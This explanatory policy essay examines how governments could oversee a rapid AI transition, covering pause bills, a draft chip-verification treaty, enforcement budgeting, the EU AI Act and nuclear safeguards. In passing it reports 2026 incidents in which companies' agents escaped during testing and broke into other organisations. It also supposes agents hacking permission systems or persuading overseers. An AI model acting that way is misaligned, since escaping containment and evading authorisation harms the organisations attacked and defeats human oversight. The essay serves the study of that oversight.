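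Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Others, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill makes such an agreement an aim of US policy and would have the new department pursue it with the State Department, but the domestic pause would not wait for other countries.

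By November, Casar had a narrower priority for the next Vongress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as Schlangen reported in *Reason*. This would target the feedback loop directly and could leave most AI products alone. Its effect would depend on where on Amodei's range the ban started. A ban on any use of AI in developing AI would outlaw coding assistants and data filters. A ban on models that build their successors without human involvement would prohibit something no company can yet do, and a company might avoid it by adding token human approval. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on which model a company uses, which can be checked in logs.

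### Checking a treaty through chips and data centres

Lifland thinks a slowdown in one country can't last long enough to make the risk very small, because he expects that to take many years and the American lead is far shorter. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The delay of 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland projects from the longer waits would fit within that lead, but a delay of several years would not. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

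Neither country would keep to a treaty for long unless it could check that the other was complying. Arms control treaties have relied on inspectors who count missiles and track nuclear material. For AI, advanced chips are the best things to count, because large training runs need thousands of them and only a few factories in the world can make them.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted an international agreement based on this idea. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without catastrophic risk, while people kept using current, safe systems. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for training GPT-4, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would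 have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a monitored site.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre, and compare sales records with the number at each site. Large sites would be hard to hide because of the electricity they use. A cluster of 30,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about three months, draws roughly 40 megawatts with its cooling and other equipment, about as much as 35,000 American homes. The cluster also produces heat that satellites can detect.

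Chips that companies bought before the treaty are a harder problem. Suppose countries have 10 million such chips between them and inspectors account for 99%. The missing 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, in seven hours, and a run of 10^26 in about a month. Inspectors would therefore need either a very accurate count or other ways to find the missing chips, such as help from intelligence agencies and employees who report violations.

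At the declared sites, inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Training a large model usually requires the chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could limit or measure that traffic. They could also require the operator to keep a record of every job, and the inspectors could then rerun a random sample on their own machines. If an operator disguised a forbidden training run as 300 ordinary jobs and inspectors reran 1% of all jobs, they would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of the disguised ones. Rerunning jobs requires access to models and data that companies and governments want to keep secret, so both sides would have to trust the inspectors' machines.

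Research would be the hardest activity to verify, because people can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard. But the treaty has to cover it, since more efficient training would make the limit on chips useless. At the speed used earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If training efficiency triples each year, then after a little over four years, 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^24 do now. Sixteen chips, which nobody would have to register, could perform those in 18 days. MIRI's draft therefore prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Checking compliance would depend on interviews, informants and oversight of the relatively few people able to do such research.

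Under the draft, responses to violations begin with measures such as sanctions and could escalate to force as a last resort. A country would need strong evidence before using the more severe responses, but the best evidence might come from spying that it was unwilling to reveal. Verification works better if it catches small violations early, when demanding an inspection is still enough.

### What the United States and China have agreed

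The US and China have agreed on much less than any such treaty would require. In a footnote, Amodei applauds the White House for steps it took around President Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The US also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. Roll Call reported that, during the week of the visit, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win overall.

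Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

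None of this limits training, counts chips or lets inspectors into a data centre. The hotline could still be useful if a swarm of agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the second government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the whole transition to superintelligence could take less than those nine years.

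### Which proposals are law

None of the proposals in the table was law in early December 2026. Two existing laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require companies to assess and report some of the same risks, but neither makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research. Employees and governments can hold Anthropic to its 14 days only by public pressure.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides | How compliance is checked | What happens to violators | When it ends |
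|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 call (not adopted) | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power | An international authority | Inspections, audits, tracking of chips and electricity | The authority could restrict deployment | No date proposed |
| Amodei's five-part outline (no law yet) | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | A federal agency | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | The government could block the model, and courts could award damages | Each wait after 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
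| Anthropic's own wait (voluntary) | Use of its newest models to improve later ones | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators can look inside the company | No legal penalty | After 14 days for each model |
| White House accord (voluntary) | How companies control and audit frontier models | The companies and their boards | Internal teams and outside auditors | No legal penalty | No date reported |
| Sanders and Casar bill (not passed) | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced AI development | A new federal department | Review of plans and models | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company | The pause ends once the department has rules; the ban is permanent |
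| MIRI's draft treaty (no government has signed) | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspections and checks on how chips are used | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | When development can continue without catastrophic risk |

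## Whether enforcement should be concentrated on the transition

A government should base its decision about when to use its limited inspectors, money and political attention more on how much risk extra effort would remove in each period than on which period has the most risk. Each addition of effort usually removes less risk than the one before, because the first inspectors at a company find the obvious faults and later ones have to search harder.

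### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% before the transition, 10% during it and 3% afterwards. A government has three units of effort to divide among these periods, and each unit assigned to a period multiplies that period's risk by e^(−1), or about 0.37. These figures are invented. The table shows the total remaining risk for different ways of dividing the effort.

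| Units before / during / after | Risk left before | Risk left during | Risk left after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 3% | 15% |
| 0 / 3 / 0 | 2% | 0.5% | 3% | 5.5% |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.7% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.33 / 1.94 / 0.73 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |

The best division of enforcement effort puts about 65% on the transition. Putting all of it there does no better than an even split. The first unit of effort on the transition removes 6.3 percentage points of risk, the second 2.3 and the third only 0.9, while the first unit on the period afterwards removes 1.9. The best division leaves the same risk in each period, because a little more effort would then reduce risk equally in any of them.

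The share of enforcement that should go to the transition depends on the budget. A government with one unit should spend all of it on the transition, but a government with twelve should spend only 41%. The share also depends on how well oversight works. If each unit spent on the transition removed only about a tenth of the remaining risk, the best share with three units would be about a third, even though most of the risk would still be in the transition.

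### Why the transition could be cheaper to police

One argument for concentrating enforcement on the transition is that regulators can inspect each developer more thoroughly when only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems. Suppose a country has 200 people qualified to inspect AI laboratories. It could send 40 to each of five frontier companies, but with 500 developers to cover, it would have fewer than one inspector for every two. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most controls on AI development but accept that governments can monitor powerful AI if only a handful of actors control it.

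Rivals may soon catch up, since open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But a rival that copied a leading model would still need a great many chips to run millions of AI researchers, so the number of companies able to sustain an intelligence explosion could stay small even after capable models become common.

Large data centres are also easy to find. Narayanan and Kapoor object that monitoring them becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. If training efficiency triples every year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would take 10,000 next year and about 120 in five years. This is a serious problem for permanent chip monitoring, but a much smaller one for monitoring during a transition that lasts a year or two. The objection is therefore a reason to use this kind of oversight while it still works.

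Concentrating enforcement on the frontier would also spare ordinary AI the strictest rules. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, distinguishes powerful AI from "Boring AI". His *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) recommends that regulators intervene only against proven risks at the frontier and leave everyone else free to experiment. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly recommends ordinary standards, audits and liability for most uses, and reserves capability thresholds, staged deployment and kill switches for extreme ones. However, ordinary AI still needs some rules, because criminals already misuse present systems.

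Frazier's demand for proof is harder to square with special oversight, because the first clear evidence of a dangerous system could be a takeover.

Finally, companies and voters may accept rules for five years that they would reject if they were permanent. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, because they force legislators to check whether the law is working. But the date could arrive in the middle of the transition, when companies have the most to gain if the law lapses.

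### Spending the effort on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the enforcement effort somewhere other than the transition. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much effect. They also expect people to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its owners would stop using it long before they let it run a factory.

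They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research might settle the question. They consider it more speculative than any other danger they discuss, and they distrust estimates of its probability because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, because a request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Against engineered diseases, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also favour early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of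 which would help whether or not superintelligence is close.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, partly because it creates single points of failure. If most software relies on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit it in all of that software, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single theft of the model would also defeat the policy. And if only a few companies have the best systems, only their own researchers can study them closely.

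This disagreement depends on how well resilience works against the dangers of the transition, as the invented figures above can illustrate. Suppose a unit of resilience works in all three periods but less well, multiplying each risk by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. One unit on the transition and two on resilience then leave a total risk of 3.2%, compared with 4.3% for the best division without resilience. If resilience does nothing against the dangers of the transition, the same choice leaves 5.5%. Email filters and DNA screening would stop some attacks by a misaligned AI system as well as attacks by people, but they would be much less useful against a system that could find ways around them faster than people could repair them.

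Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy also offers little protection against what happens inside an AI company. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but the company that trained it can start using it to develop the next one that same week.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved some way towards this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still think the break-ins of 2026 support their belief in gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.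 They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they regard standards for how the companies are run as a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

In a note that September, Narayanan, a leading sceptic of the intelligence explosion, doubted that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. He expected that people would still be needed for the work between tasks that nobody can specify precisely enough to delegate. He considered this human bottleneck essential for control, and thought control could fail in a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people. He called that loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Others fear that an intelligence explosion would begin at roughly this point.

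A related argument is that governments should limit what AI systems can do and find out, whatever their intelligence. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates agents that search for new capabilities by testing hypotheses. A smarter agent picks better hypotheses but takes as long to test each one. In a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When certain steps required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because it already wasted little time on bad hypotheses and now spent most of its time waiting for permission.

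This supports putting permission checks on AI agents now and keeping them permanently. However, the simulated agents had to wait for authorisation, while a real agent might hack the system that grants it or persuade the person in charge. Luuk acknowledges that protection is weaker in digital domains, where testing is fast, and much of AI research is digital.

### Preparing before the transition

A government has to start hiring inspectors well before it needs them. They must first get training, security clearances, secure computers and a legal right to enter, and companies need time to set up the logs that inspectors will read.

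We can change the three-period example without resilience so that each unit spent on the transition works only half as well (multiplying the risk by e^(−0.5)) unless the government has first spent one unit on preparation. Spending three units on an unprepared transition then leaves a total risk of 7.2%. Spending one unit on preparation and two on the transition leaves 6.4%, even if the preparation does nothing about the earlier dangers, and 5.1% if the new inspectors also reduce those dangers as in the first table. So even someone who cares only about the transition should want to spend a good part of the effort before it.

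Those who want enforcement concentrated on the transition can accept this, because preparing for the transition is a way of concentrating on it. But the preparation has to start early, because Europe's experience suggests that it takes years.

### What the EU can already do

The EU's AI Act is the main example of a regime for advanced AI that applies whether or not a transition is under way. The act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office spent the year in between collecting information, discussing compliance with companies and building the structures and skills it would need. A government that began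 a similar process at the start of a two-year transition could enforce nothing until the transition was over.

The AI Office now has substantial powers. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

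Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines for intentional or negligent violations can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. That is a serious penalty, but a company that expected superintelligence to make it worth trillions might pay it. Losing the European market would cost the company more, but it could still use a model it had withdrawn from sale to build the next one.

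The Commission's first test came from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. In October, the Office sent formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

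By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. January would be about six months after the companies disclosed the break-ins. That delay may be reasonable for a new agency handling its first case, but half of a one-year transition would pass before the formal investigation began.

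Lawyers also dispute whether the act covers the incidents, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped, so some lawyers think the act does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

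The same dispute affects the use of AI to build more AI. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally, and proposes a way to reconcile the act's provisions. On that reading, the act exempts testing before a company starts using a system but applies once the company puts the system to work, because it defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo adds that developers of covered models must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

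This reading makes sense of the text, but it leaves two gaps that matter for the transition. First, the act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A general model that also drafts contracts would not qualify, but a company might claim the exemption for a model it built only to do AI research. Second, the words "in the Union" could exclude research that American companies do entirely in California. Pistillo considers other routes, such as the act's coverage of systems whose output people use in the EU, but no court has settled the question.

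A law written for the transition could explicitly cover internal use, as California's SB 53 already does for risk reports. But its inspectors would need time to gain the experience that European inspectors are gaining now. Legislators could address this by giving an existing agency the extra powers in advance, to take effect when a trigger is met.

### Emergency powers that stay

A government that gains the power to block an AI model may be reluctant to give it up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, calls an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown that harm will occur, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features an intervention has,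 the stronger the justification it needs.

Some worry that controls on AI would keep growing. Because rivals can match leading models within months, a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps the publication of research. The next powerful digital technology would bring demands for similar controls.

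Governments have given up some powers and kept others. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for reading private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand government surveillance in the United States.

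Expiry dates help less if the people who hold a power can renew it themselves. US presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, yet the one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later. A power that Congress has to vote to renew can also last a long time, but its opponents get a chance to end it. Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, and the government used it to collect phone records. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until letting it lapse in 2020.

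Officials could be particularly tempted to abuse special oversight of AI because it would give them knowledge of the most capable systems and influence over who may build them. A president could, for example, block a critic's model while approving a supporter's. Kapoor and Narayanan already see the decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying use of government power.

The best reply is that power could also become concentrated without inspectors, since a few executives could control the most capable systems in the world. Neither voters nor courts would know what they were doing with them. Kapoor and Narayanan's second feature also fits misuse better than loss of control, because if a company's own agents break into other organisations, rules for that company burden the party responsible.

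A legislature could also limit the powers by letting inspectors see a company's logs and delay the use of a model, but not operate the model or choose who uses it. Officials would have to give reasons that a court could review, and the powers would lapse unless the legislature voted to keep them. Those limits would make abuse harder, though a government that controlled both the legislature and the courts could still remove them.

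### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulation can also benefit the companies it is meant to restrain. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's, for example by keeping out competitors.

Anthropic has an interest in the rules for its own industry, and its staff know far more about frontier models than most officials do. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favour established companies and so increase the concentration of power that Amodei fears. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million.

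Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties. Frazier reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. An exemption also can't help a challenger that has grown just large enough to lose it, just as the challenger might start to threaten the leaders. A government could reduce the burden on such a company by charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for the inspectors itself.

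Concentrated oversight is easier to defend than broad licensing against the charge that regulation protects leading companies. Requiring every AI developer to get a licence would protect the leaders from newcomers, whereas sending inspectors to five companies puts most of the burden on the leaders. A compulsory wait before a company uses its best model in research also delays the company more if the new model is better. If the leader's new model would double the speed of its research, a 90-day wait sets it back 45 days. If a follower's new model would speed up its research by only a fifth, the same wait sets it back 15 days.

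A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good. More useful questions are who writes the safety tests, who pays the testers and whether a small rival could pass. On those questions, voluntary arrangements look worse than the law Amodei wants, because they let a company choose its own evaluators and limit what those evaluators publish.

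### The precedent of enriched uranium

Nuclear safeguards are an example of inspection concentrated on one critical stage. Much of the knowledge needed to build a simple nuclear weapon is public, but the plutonium or highly enriched uranium it requires is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore tracks nuclear material and pays special attention to the plants that could produce it in weapons-usable form.

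Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors typically contains about 4%, and uranium for weapons about 90%. Reaching 4% takes about two thirds of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, although the step from 4% to 90% looks like the dangerous one. Inspectors therefore have to watch plants that make ordinary fuel, because if they waited for a plant to start making weapons-grade material, they would arrive near the end of the process.

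Safeguards have probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 by 1975, and there are nine today, although alliances and the cost of weapons also discouraged countries from building them. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that nonproliferation has taken great effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around.

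Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered the major programme only after the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but some of the secret work took place at the same nuclear complex that inspectors visited. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. The safeguards also did little to stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, from building nuclear weapons.

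An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it checked only the training runs that companies declared. Its job would also be harder, because the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and better software might cut it by two-thirds every year. Better software will not similarly reduce the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

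The nuclear precedent also concentrates on a step in production, whereas special oversight of the transition would concentrate on a period of time. Inspectors still watch enrichment plants more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, because a country could start making weapons material at any time. The equivalent step in AI might be first letting a new model work on its successor. Every frontier company repeats that step with each generation, so inspectors who watched it would have no obvious date to stop.
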